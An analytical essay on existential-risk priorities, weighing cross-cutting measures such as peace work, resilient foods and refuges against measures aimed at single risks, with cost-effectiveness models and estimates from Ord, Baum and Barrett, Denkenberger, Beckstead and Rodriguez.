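If the danger is temporary, a measure gains a lot by lasting until the danger ends and almost nothing by lasting another eight centuries. The 107v in the last row is unachievable in practice, because most of it depends on the measure working for something like a hundred thousand years. A cross-cutting measure that lasted through both dangerous centuries would need to cut risk by 5% to equal a specific measure that cut it by 10% for this century alone. This advantage is smaller than in the constant-risk case, where a permanent measure needed to cut risk by only 2%.

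Ord's chapter supports placing a high value on acting now. He assumes that if humanity survives the near-term risk, a vast future follows. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% then multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Thorstad's simplest model has the same multiplier but assumes a much smaller future, worth only 4v, so the gain is 0.05v.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. *High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting it to:

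- Humanity might become wiser. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would happen quickly or reduce risk enough. For example, if a country with a twentieth of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, existential risk would matter at most twenty times as much to it, which he thinks is far too small a change.
- Richer societies might spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which they do so fast enough to drive risk towards zero. But it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who think that risk is high worry about technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, though each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.
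- People might settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but a pathogen or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth might also reach a colony on Mars.

The paper sets aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

These objections weaken the case for expecting safety soon, but they don't show that risk will remain high for ever, which is also a strong claim. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a one in five billion chance of surviving another 10,000 years. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a similar model for this kind of reason. The model's yearly extinction risk was still 1 in 10,000 after the dangerous period, so any advanced civilisation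 had practically no chance of lasting a million years. A donor who gives even a modest probability to a short dangerous period should probably base the decision mainly on that possibility, because the gains are so much larger if it is true.

### Lowering one risk while raising another

Unlike the measures discussed so far, some lower one risk but raise another. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) gives the example of nuclear power, which can reduce global warming but increase the risk of nuclear war. Asteroid deflection may have a similar problem, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord and others oppose research on deflection partly for this reason.

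In the invented case with four risks, halving the 1% risk would remove half a percentage point of risk. If the same measure raised the 10% risk to 10.5%, it would cancel the whole benefit. A specialist in the smaller risk could easily overlook that increase and count the measure as a success.

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose addressing this by putting all the risks into one analysis. An analyst would estimate how much each action lowers the total probability of a global catastrophe, then divide that reduction by the action's cost. Choosing what to fund is then a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to fit the most valuable set of items into a limited space.

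The best single project may not belong in the best set of projects a donor can afford. Suppose a donor has $10 million. One project costs $6 million and would lower the total risk by 0.7 points, while two others cost $5 million each and would lower it by 0.5 points each. The $6 million project does more per dollar, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. The donor would do better to fund the two $5 million projects, which together would lower the risk by 1 point.

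Baum and Barrett add that actions and risks interact, so an analyst should compare whole sets of actions against whole systems of risks. One of their examples is the decision to launch a superintelligent AI, which could cause a catastrophe if its goals were unsafe but might help prevent every other kind if they were safe. Suppose a launch carried a 10% risk of extinction and would remove all other risks if it went well. Launching would be a mistake if those other risks totaled 4%, but it might be justified if they totaled 15%. Decision-makers would therefore need good estimates of the risks from pandemics and nuclear war as well as from AI.

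The method's results are only as reliable as those estimates. Baum and Barrett's basic formula treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, a simplification they acknowledge, and they describe the risk from superintelligence as inherently ambiguous. In an earlier article about the project, *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Baum said he did not yet know whether emerging technologies or global warming deserved priority. He also thought that the best action would depend on each person's skills and opportunities, and that analysts should check what others are already doing.

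Existential risk researchers can also recommend responses that do more harm than good, a danger that *Democratising Risk* calls "response risk". This danger applies to both risk-specific and cross-cutting measures, but researchers have to check a cross-cutting measure's effects on more risks. For instance, an agency with power over many dangerous technologies could reduce accidents in all of them and still do harm if a government misused that power.

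### Insurance against unknown risks

Carey's point about unanticipated risks also favours cross-cutting work, because nobody can design a specific measure against an unknown risk. Suppose that unknown risks add 5 percentage points to the four known ones. A measure that covers everything except the 10% risk then covers 9.1 percentage points of risk instead of 4.1, so it needs to cut those risks by only 11%, instead of 24%, to equal a one-tenth cut in the 10% risk. If it works only half as well against unknown risks as against known ones, it needs to cut the known ones by about 15%.

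The 5% is a guess, and it would be hard to replace with a measurement. If unknown risks added only 0.5%, the required cut would still be about 22%. Forethought raises the question of whether people are currently missing any existential risks, but doesn't answer it. The argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks the unknown risks are large compared with the known ones that a cross-cutting measure covers.

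The measure also has to work against the disaster that actually occurs. Stored food would help if an unknown disaster ruined harvests, but not if it killed everyone within days. A treaty that names particular pathogens would not cover a new kind of weapon. General rules might. Baum and Barrett describe a proposal for one treaty on all emerging technologies, with common standards for laboratory safety, public input and oversight of scientific publications. Specific research can also help, because people who study one technology closely may be the first to notice a danger nobody had considered.

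Uncertainty about the size of known risks is a stronger argument for cross-cutting interventions. Baum and Barrett point out that when one action reduces two risks, it matters less which of the two is larger. Suppose a donor knows that four risks are 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.1%, but not which is which. A specific measure that cuts one of them by a tenth might lower the total risk by a full percentage point or by only a hundredth of one, with an average of about 0.35 points. A measure that cuts all four by 2.5% would lower the total by that average amount for certain, so the two measures have the same expected benefit, as they would if the four risks were equal.

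Few people know so little, but a donor who strongly doubts the published estimates should put more weight on cross-cutting work than the estimates alone would suggest, as long as that work addresses every risk that might turn out to be the largest.

### Whether the risks are too different

The strength of all these arguments depends on how well one measure can work against several dangers. The commenter on Carey's post expected many of the most effective interventions to be risk-specific, because the dangers differ so much. A telescope can't detect a pathogen, for example, and a vaccine can't change the goals of an AI system. A measure that applies to every danger might therefore reduce each one very little.

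Baum and Barrett's survey of remedies supports part of this objection. They say the details of a safe design differ by technology and that preventing natural disasters usually requires specific measures. Hardening an electricity grid is also less general than it sounds, because it protects the grid from solar storms and electromagnetic attack but not from most other dangers.

Baum and Barrett also find a good deal of overlap among risks with similar causes. Changes in energy and agriculture can reduce climate change, biodiversity loss and ocean acidification. Better relations between countries can make both nuclear and biological war less likely. Technologies such as AI and biotechnology need different safety features, but governments can regulate them through some of the same institutions. Baum and Barrett think resilience helps against every risk except those that would kill everyone in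 the initial disaster, such as superintelligent AI and certain physics experiments.

So the objection is too strong if it means that shared remedies don't exist, but it is harder to judge as a claim about which remedies are most effective. Forethought lists the choice between "broad" and "narrow" ways of reducing existential risk as an open question, and Baum and Barrett classify remedies without measuring how much each one reduces risk per dollar.

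Even if the commenter is right, risk-specific work is better only if the risk it targets is large enough. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimates that existential risk over roughly the next century is one in six overall and one in a thousand from climate change. On those figures, halving the risk from climate change would lower the total by 0.05 percentage points, and a cross-cutting measure could do as much by cutting all risks by 0.3%. To match a halving of natural risks, which Ord puts at one in ten thousand, it would need to cut all risks by only 0.03%. A weak measure that reached the largest risks could therefore do more good than an excellent one aimed at a small risk. The dissimilarity argument is much more persuasive for work on engineered pandemics and AI, where many of the people who give high estimates think most of the danger lies.

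## Cross-cutting work on underlying conditions

A single measure could reduce several of the largest risks by changing the conditions that give rise to them. Governments that expect to fight each other are more likely to use nuclear weapons, less likely to share news of an outbreak, and more tempted to deploy untested technology. Making them less hostile might lower all three risks. Weak institutions, poor forecasting and failures of coordination can also increase several risks at once.

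### Risk factors and security factors

Ord introduced the term "existential risk factor" in *The Precipice* (2020). The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Existential risk factor* defines it as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it. Read literally, this definition of a risk factor would include direct causes of catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen. *Politics, Policy, and Security from a Broad Longtermist Perspective* (Aird, 2021) restricts the terms to things that change the probability without directly causing or preventing a catastrophe. Its examples include war, economic stagnation and the spread of democracy.

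In *Risks from great power conflicts*, Tse (2018) compares conflict between great powers to tobacco, which can kill in several ways, including lung cancer. Persuading people to stop smoking reduces several diseases without treating any of them. The comparison isn't perfect, because a large enough war could also kill everyone by itself, which makes war a risk as well as a risk factor.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe risk factors as conditions that weaken the three layers of defence. Even a war that stays regional can make governments less willing to cooperate, and many defences depend on cooperation. When one condition weakens all three layers, its effects multiply. If bad international relations made each of the factors c, g and e 20% higher, the probability of extinction from that risk would be 73% higher (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). A reform that lowered each factor by 10% would cut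 the probability by 27%. Few conditions will affect every layer equally, but small effects on each can still combine into a large one.

Some risk factors are sudden events. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack on one airport diverted planes to another, which became so congested that planes had to taxi along the runway, and two collided. Two global catastrophes in quick succession could likewise cause extinction when neither would have alone. Other risk factors build up slowly. For example, as countries specialise and come to depend on one another for essential goods, survivors of a disaster may find it harder to rebuild.

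### From great-power tension to several catastrophes

Suppose two nuclear powers believe they will probably be at war within ten years. Each fears the other will get a decisive new weapon first, so each spends more on military technology and less time testing it. *Preventing Great Power Conflict*, Effective Thesis' guide for students choosing research topics, applies this to AI. Countries in a race might neglect safety and so become more likely to build a system whose goals conflict with human values. The same haste in a military biology laboratory could let a pathogen escape. In the three-layer model, this haste raises c for at least two risks.

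The race also increases the tension, so each can make the other worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a path on which competition over AI raises tension until some unpredictable event sets off a war.

The two governments also stop sharing information. When a new disease appears in one country, officials keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness. By the time the rest of the world finds out, the outbreak is too large to contain, which raises g for pandemics. Effective Thesis points out that conflict between major powers could damage coordination on pandemics and climate change even without a war.

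A false warning of incoming missiles is more likely to start a nuclear war when everyone already expects one, because officers are more likely to believe it. In a quiet year, they would probably suspect a fault. Poor communication adds to the danger. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, recount that Kennedy and Khrushchev found the delays between their messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis so dangerous that they set up a direct written link.

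If war breaks out and humanity survives it, people will have fewer resources for the next disaster, because bombing will have wrecked hospitals, farms and factories, and countries will have used up their stores. A natural pandemic that the pre-war world would have survived might then leave too few people to recover, so e goes up for a risk unrelated to the war.

Some interventions act on only one link in this chain. A direct line between leaders makes a mistaken launch less likely but does nothing about a pathogen. Diplomacy that eased the original tension would weaken every link. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) suggests calming regional conflicts that could draw in the great powers, protecting democracy within those powers (because democracies are less likely to fight one another) and promoting cultural exchange. All of these are much harder to achieve than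 setting up a direct line.

Tension between governments may also do some good. Rivals are less likely to copy each other's mistakes, and military research can produce vaccines and detectors as well as weapons. The overall effect of tension is probably still harmful, but counting only the ways it increases risk would overstate the harm.

### Estimates for great-power war

One way to measure a risk factor is by how much total existential risk would fall without it. Wiblin and colleagues report Ord's estimate that great-power war adds more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. That is at least 6% of his estimate of total existential risk and about a hundred times his figure for all natural risks. If the added risk is proportional to the chance of war, making war 1% less likely would reduce existential risk about as much as eliminating every natural risk.

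This estimate is a personal judgement, and such judgements can quickly become outdated. Ord later recalled writing in *The Precipice* that a great-power war within the decade seemed almost unthinkable. He added that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war.

Other published estimates are narrower. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. This presumably excludes a catastrophe caused by an unsafe AI system that a country built during a tense peace, though such a catastrophe would count towards the importance of tension as a risk factor.

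In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin (2022) discuss Clare's earlier estimate that the chance of an extinction-level war this century is just under 1%. Clare started by assuming that wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths would keep breaking out at their historical rate of about one every two years, which would mean roughly 39 more by 2100. For the total risk to be near 1%, each war would need about a one in 4,000 chance of killing everyone.

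We can't directly check that chance against any past war. The Second World War killed 50 to 80 million people, and a war that killed everyone alive today would kill at least a hundred times as many. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how an analyst extrapolates from past wars to far larger ones. Clare and Martin call their estimate simple and rough. Tse cites a similar figure, a 1% risk of nuclear extinction this century, from academics at a conference in Oxford, but they also relied on judgement.

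A forum post also titled *Great power conflict* doubts that current military capabilities pose a direct existential risk. It adds that the long-term consequences of a war are hard to evaluate because they depend on technological progress and AI safety afterwards. If so, most of the danger comes from future weapons and indirect effects, which nobody can estimate from past wars.

### Broad and targeted work

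Targeted work is risk-specific, while broad work tries to put people in a better position to deal with whatever risks they face, for example by making them wiser or more cooperative. Broad work is cross-cutting, but some cross-cutting work isn't broad. A food stockpile helps after several kinds of disaster but doesn't improve people's judgment or cooperation.

Much of the debate takes place among longtermists, who think that effects on the far future are the most important feature of people's actions today. Greaves and Tarsney report that Nick Beckstead, one of the first philosophers to defend this view at length, held that what matters most is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which humanity's descendants develop. This framing supports a wide search for interventions, since preventing extinction is one way to improve the trajectory, but better education, better institutions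 and lasting peace might be others.

Greaves and Tarsney think most interventions with a robust longtermist case reduce existential risks from technology, directly or indirectly. Better education, for example, could produce more capable scientists and officials, and voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons. With better forecasting, governments could learn earlier when advanced AI will arrive and who will build it, and more effective institutions would be more likely to act on that information.

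Their best-supported example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's proposal to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum standards of the International Health Regulations, which more than half of countries did not meet. Greaves and Tarsney are convinced that, on most of the available estimates of extinction risk from pandemics, this would save more expected lives per dollar than malaria nets, even if reducing that risk were its only benefit. But the calculation covers only pandemics, so it is stronger evidence for indirect work than for cross-cutting work.

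For some broad goals, even the direction of the effect is unclear. Economic growth might bring safety sooner, as in Aschenbrenner's model, but it might also bring advanced AI sooner, before the governments and companies that control it have acquired better values. Greaves and Tarsney can't tell whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk.

Forethought asks whether promoting good institutions or global peace tends to reduce existential risk more effectively than narrow work, such as reducing the risk from bioengineered pandemics. It also gives a reason to favour work on underlying conditions. Averting an asteroid strike saves an average world, but narrowly averting a nuclear war saves a world that was prone to nuclear war, whose future is presumably worth less. Stopping one war leaves that tendency in place, whereas better relations between countries would reduce it and so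 make the future more valuable.

Nobody has settled how to divide effort between broad and targeted work. Aird thinks that both deserve substantial weight and that people should choose between them mainly by what others neglect and what they do well themselves. In 2021 his impression was that longtermists were giving much more weight to targeted work. That is a reason for some of them to move towards broad work, but only if the rest of the world isn't already doing it.

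### Starting from vulnerability instead of hazards

Most lists of catastrophic risks are lists of hazards, such as asteroids, pathogens and nuclear weapons. Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research edited by Nuño Sempere, argues that effective altruists and forecasters pay too little attention to the other factors that contribute to a disaster. Disaster researchers distinguish the hazard from exposure (who and what is in its path) and vulnerability (what makes them likely to suffer harm). They also consider people's capacity to cope and the response to the disaster. An earthquake does far more damage to a village with badly built houses and no warning system than to one that has prepared.

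*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) applied these ideas to existential risk. According to Cooke, the vulnerabilities it lists include the lack of effective governance institutions and the growing similarity of economies and societies around the world. When societies are similar, a shock that overwhelms one may overwhelm them all. Either weakness could worsen the harm from many different hazards, so this approach leads naturally to cross-cutting work.

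In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin and colleagues (2018) classified risks by the critical systems a disaster would damage, how it would spread, and why people might fail to prevent or limit it. Their catalogue includes 45 critical systems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this classification can help identify weak points that matter to many risks. A system that many hazards could damage may be worth protecting even if no single hazard would justify the cost.

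Cooke imagines a case that is hard to place on a list of hazards. Climate change, inequality and AI-assisted misinformation drive terrorists to release several engineered pathogens, and humanity dies out largely because governments respond badly. Someone classifying risks by hazard would call this an engineered pandemic and recommend tighter control of pathogens. Liu and colleagues' approach would draw attention to the governments' poor response, and Avin and colleagues' to the health systems that collapsed and the airports through which the disease spread. Somebody could have intervened at any of these points.

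Hazards still matter when analysis starts from vulnerability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a natural and an engineered pandemic might damage the same systems and spread in the same way, yet call for different policies. Better laboratory rules, for example, would not stop a virus from jumping from bats to people. A vulnerability such as "lack of effective governance" is also too general to guide a donor's choice of what to fund. And if a hazard would kill everyone however well they had prepared, work on vulnerability can do little. For a hostile AI, Cooke advises asking how people came to be exposed to it and what could have stopped anyone from building it, which is ordinary prevention.

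### Thin effects and crowded fields

The worry that a broad measure may barely reduce each risk is especially serious here, because the effects are so indirect. For a cultural exchange to help, it has to improve relations between two countries, better relations have to make war less likely, and a lower chance of war has to reduce existential risk. If a programme made great-power war 0.1% less likely, it would lower existential risk by about 0.001 percentage points on Ord's estimate. Although tiny, this reduction is a tenth of his figure for all natural risks, so a cheap programme could be worthwhile.

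A stronger objection is that the field is crowded. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* notes that thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on war. Greaves and Tarsney explain that goals like peace and education attract this attention partly because they bring large near-term benefits. Further progress may be so hard that an extra dollar does less good than it would on malaria nets, even counting the effect on existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney are even more doubtful about trying to permanently improve values and institutions, since people have been trying to influence both for thousands of years.

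Supporters of broad work reply that a crowded field can still have neglected areas. Aird agrees that many people work on peace and democracy but thinks they overlook questions that matter for the long term. When he wrote, he knew of no organisation with more than a couple of longtermist researchers covering a range of such topics. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, too few people understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI. Greaves and Tarsney regard long-term forecasting as quite neglected.

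These gaps may exist partly because governments are divided into separate departments. A defence ministry deals with war and a health ministry with disease, but perhaps neither is responsible for how a war would weaken the response to a pandemic. Cooke, summarising an argument by Karin Kuhlemann, says that slow-building problems with many causes don't fit any existing institution and are hard to fund.

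This reply supports filling particular gaps rather than funding peace work in general, and some of those gaps aren't cross-cutting. Wiblin and colleagues report that the Biological Weapons Convention had just four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's, but the convention deals with only one class of weapon. The evidence is also several years old, and diplomacy over AI in particular may be less neglected now.

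### Results that nobody can see

Supporters of peace work will also find it hard to show that they have achieved anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme cuts the yearly chance of great-power war from 0.5% to 0.4%. The chance of getting through 50 years without such a war then rises from 78% to 82%. Fifty peaceful years would be almost as likely if the programme had done nothing, so they would be very weak evidence that it had worked.

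Greaves and Tarsney suggest that people should perhaps start by assuming that any given choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and move only slightly from that assumption if the evidence that a project does better is weak and ambiguous. This counts against ambitious claims for broad work, but it also applies to targeted work with equally speculative effects.

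Intermediate results can help. A forecasting team can compare its predictions with what happened, and a government can test whether warnings reach the people who need them. These checks are more convincing for forecasting and crisis communication than for cultural exchange, where success is harder to define.

Well-intentioned work can also do harm. Wiblin and colleagues report that an international treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's wartime programme, because weapons the Western powers wanted to ban were thought to be especially good. Aird warns that attempts to spread democracy by changing other countries' governments could cause wars or encourage those governments to seek weapons of mass destruction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that blaming people more severely for creating risks may lead them to hide the risks, and that closer global coordination can make countries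 so interdependent that trouble spreads more easily.

Experts disagree about what would make war less likely. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) criticises an international order that relies on national security, collective defence and deterrence. He recommends restoring relations between the great powers and moving towards "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of at each other's expense. Someone who believes deterrence has kept the peace would worry that weakening it could start a war. A donor has to take a side in this dispute to judge whether a project lowers or raises risk.

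Like other cross-cutting work, broad work can help against dangers that nobody has foreseen. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", but within a few years he was running the world's first reactor. Nobody in the early 1930s could have designed a good treaty on nuclear weapons, but better relations between the great powers would have made those weapons less dangerous once they were built. However, many people worked for peace in the 1930s and failed.

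### General and specific measures within AI risk

The choice between broad and narrow measures also arises within a single field. Chin examines six catastrophic risks from AI, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden or gradual loss of control. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from one system or several interacting, and whether it develops through feedback. The same measure may work against risks that share a feature. For example, attacks with biological weapons and cyberattacks both involve deliberate misuse, so developers could help prevent both by checking who their customers are and protecting their models from theft.

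Chin then traces the path from hazard to harm for each risk to find measures specific to it. For a biological attack, developers could limit what a biological design tool can do, or governments could prepare to contain the resulting pandemic. For a cyberattack, operators of essential services could strengthen their defences. An identity check is therefore risk-specific when one compares AI with asteroids and pandemics, but general when one compares different AI risks.

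The paper doesn't establish which kind of measure is better. Chin assigns no probabilities, acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and presents each path as one of many ways the harm could happen. For geopolitical risk, though, Chin finds that the relevant measures concern relations between countries more than how companies develop AI. On that path, even someone concerned only with AI would have a reason to fund diplomacy.

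## Cross-cutting work on consequences: food, refuges, recovery and emergency planning

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could dim the sun for years, and so could a supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact. Research on how to feed people without sunlight therefore helps prepare for all three disasters.

### Food without sunlight

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) sort food disasters by size. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for five to ten years and destroy most of the world's harvests. Volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts are less likely causes of the same problem. The world might lose about a tenth of its food in smaller disasters, such as a regional nuclear war, a new crop disease, abrupt climate change in one region, or extreme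 weather on several continents at once.

The world stores about half a year's food. If the sun were blocked for five years, about 90% of the people who survived the war would starve, according to one estimate the paper cites. The estimate assumes that trade continues but that there is no aid, migration or further fighting. In principle, a 10% food shortfall needn't starve anyone, because people could waste less food and stop turning crops into fuel and animal feed. But prices might rise beyond what the poorest could pay, and the expected deaths are 500 million according to another study the paper cites.

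Stockpiles are a poor answer to the larger disaster. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive and might take too long, and doing so quickly would leave millions more people malnourished today. Denkenberger and colleagues favour "resilient foods", which depend less on sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen make edible protein. Seaweed tolerates dim, cold conditions, and simple greenhouses might still work in the tropics. In theory, these foods could supply everyone's calories several times over. The work needed now is mostly research, pilot plants and planning, and the cheapest step is making sure national leaders would hear about the options in a crisis.

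These foods would help in only some disasters. Several need factories and electricity, most of which would survive if the sun were blocked. A severe solar storm would instead cut off power while crops kept growing. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues modelled that problem separately in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They were 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on it would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety, though they thought AI safety was more important overall and deserved more money in total.

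### What the food estimates assume

The resilient foods paper also uses AI safety as its benchmark, because people who work on existential risk had made it a top priority. AI safety here means research to stop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every human task at least as well as people) from causing a catastrophe. The paper compares resilient foods and AI safety by how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar protects.

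The model has two versions. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, drawing partly on a survey of researchers, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. Each input is a range of values, and the table gives the averages.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
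| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of the world's food | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 30% |

Resilient foods come out ahead of AI safety in both versions. The chance that the 100 millionth dollar spent on them would do more good than another dollar for AI safety is 84% in the survey version and 93% in Sandberg's. For the next dollar spent in 2022, the figures were 98% and 99%. These are so high because Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of a dollar falls in proportion to the amount already spent, so the advantage should shrink as resilient foods receive more money. Less than $1 million had gone directly to resilient foods, while they assumed $3 billion for AI safety.

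Multiplying the averages gives a rough breakdown of the benefit. In the survey version, 20 years of preparation would save about 1.5% of humanity's potential by limiting the harm from nuclear war and 2.3% by limiting the harm from the smaller shortfalls. In Sandberg's version, nearly all the benefit comes from limiting the harm from nuclear war, because he thinks a 10% shortfall would do almost no lasting harm.

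The survey's answers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. At 3% a year, about three of the smaller shortfalls would occur each century, and if each reduced humanity's potential by 13%, together they would reduce it by about a third. Yet total existential risk over the next century is only 16% in the part of the model that deals with AI. Both figures could be right only if most of the loss came from outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe. The survey was also small, with replies from a quarter of the 32 researchers contacted, including two of the paper's own authors.

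Sandberg's more modest inputs avoid this conflict. In his version, the next dollar is still 100 times as valuable as a dollar spent on AI safety, and the 100 millionth dollar is three times as valuable. But both versions make the same assumptions about AI, which imply a risk of about 5% over the century. The value of AI safety rises in proportion to that risk, so if the risk were 16%, the threefold advantage would disappear and the hundredfold one would fall to about thirtyfold.

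The paper acknowledges that advanced AI would also end the benefits of resilient foods early, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If it arrived in 15 years, the benefits would last only a fifth of Sandberg's 75 years. Spending the first few million dollars would still be justified after changes like these, but spending the 100 millionth would not be if many of them were made.

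Denkenberger and colleagues found that their result reversed only when three to five of the most important inputs took pessimistic values at once. They add that their real confidence is well below the model's output because the long-run future is so hard to predict. The Unjournal commissioned outside evaluations of the paper, and the authors published a reply. Taylor (2023) summarises the evaluations in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*.

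Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can ignore most of this dispute. According to an earlier estimate cited in the paper, preparing for the smaller shortfalls would cost between $0.20 and $400 per life saved.

### A lifeboat for humanity

Resilient foods are meant to keep billions of people alive, while a refuge might hold only 150. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, defends refuges as protection against disasters nobody has foreseen. Engineers fit ships with lifeboats because they can't predict every way a ship might sink. Jebari's equivalent of a lifeboat is an isolated underground shelter that is always occupied.

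The shelter needs a permanent crew because some pathogens spread long before anyone falls ill, so someone rushing into an ordinary bunker may already be infected. Jebari would choose residents of reproductive age at random, as courts choose jurors, and replace them about once a year. Newcomers would first spend a few weeks in quarantine. A small staff of engineers, doctors and gardeners would live with them, and indoor farms, fish tanks and a small nuclear reactor would sustain everyone for decades. A submarine with a crew of 155 costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a shelter would cost far less than $700 billion, Jebari's estimate for a Moon colony of 80.

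Jebari wants the refuge's location to be a state secret, but with a new crew each year, about 3,000 people would have lived there after two decades. If the crews changed at the wrong time, the new crew could also bring in a pathogen that stayed undetected for longer than the quarantine.

Beckstead (2015) raises a more basic objection in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* Building a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Beckstead thinks at least one of these conditions usually fails, often because so many people already live in accidental refuges. In 2014 the US Navy had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with food for about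 four and a half months. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and have little exposure to diseases from elsewhere.

A refuge would not protect people from some catastrophes. A hostile AI could find and kill the people inside, and a nearby supernova could damage the environment for longer than they could stay there. Nuclear war, asteroids and eruptions would leave many people alive outside the refuge. Beckstead finds only two cases in which people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors. One is a pandemic designed to kill everyone, and the other is the use of cobalt bombs, hypothetical nuclear weapons that would spread long-lasting radiation. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, and it might be impossible to spread the material evenly enough to kill everyone outside.

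On this analysis, a refuge is much less cross-cutting than it looks, because its strongest use is against a single risk. But accidental refuges would give less protection against an engineered pandemic than one might expect from the numbers. Submarines have to return to port within months. Isolated peoples might survive but, as Beckstead concedes, they may be less likely to rebuild an industrial society. A staffed refuge could keep people isolated for longer than a submarine and preserve technical knowledge that isolated peoples don't have.

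Refuges might also help when many other people survive. They would hold a tiny share of the world's food and skills, but their occupants would already have food, tools and skills in one place, while scattered survivors might struggle to organise themselves. Beckstead considers this one of the more promising arguments. *Islands as refuges for surviving* reports a similar, later argument from Jebari that refuges could pass on culture and give survivors somewhere to gather. It also considers remote islands as a partial substitute. These are cut off from the mainland, but aircraft and ships can still reach them, so adding underground or underwater shelters would protect people better.

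The two authors also disagree about unknown disasters. Beckstead argues that refuges would add little in almost every known case, so they would probably add little in unknown ones too. This is a sensible default, but it relies on a short list of known dangers, and the case for refuges is strongest for engineered pandemics, a danger created by recent technology. Beckstead conjectures that money would do more good in biosecurity, nuclear security, or tests of how quickly the world could expand food production in a crisis.

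### Whether collapse would lead to extinction

The value of both food and refuges depends on how well survivors would manage without them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls this perhaps the largest uncertainty in the study of global catastrophes. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez examines part of this uncertainty by asking whether humanity would die out within about a generation of a collapse. By collapse she means that almost all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power and government, stop working at the same time for more than six months.

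If a pandemic killed half the world's population but left buildings and the climate unharmed, she thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely, and she doubts that civilisation would collapse. She considers extinction very unlikely after a nuclear winter that killed 90% of people, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors in a damaged and colder world. Her estimate of the chance of extinction passes 50% only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

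Food left in shops, warehouses and grain stores might feed survivors for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people live by subsistence farming.

Rodriguez also takes seriously the concern that city dwellers might be helpless after a collapse, as the members of the Franklin expedition were in the Arctic. More than 100 of them died where Inuit had lived for thousands of years. They were fit, trained and well supplied, but they didn't know the local hunting techniques. Rodriguez replies that if half of humanity died and only a tenth of the surviving subsistence farmers could go on farming, more than 50 million people would probably still have the skills and resources to survive.

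Rodriguez supposes that 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but she finds it implausible that groups of that size would be so likely to fail. Only one group needs to survive, because she estimates that the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth is between 100 and 1,000 people.

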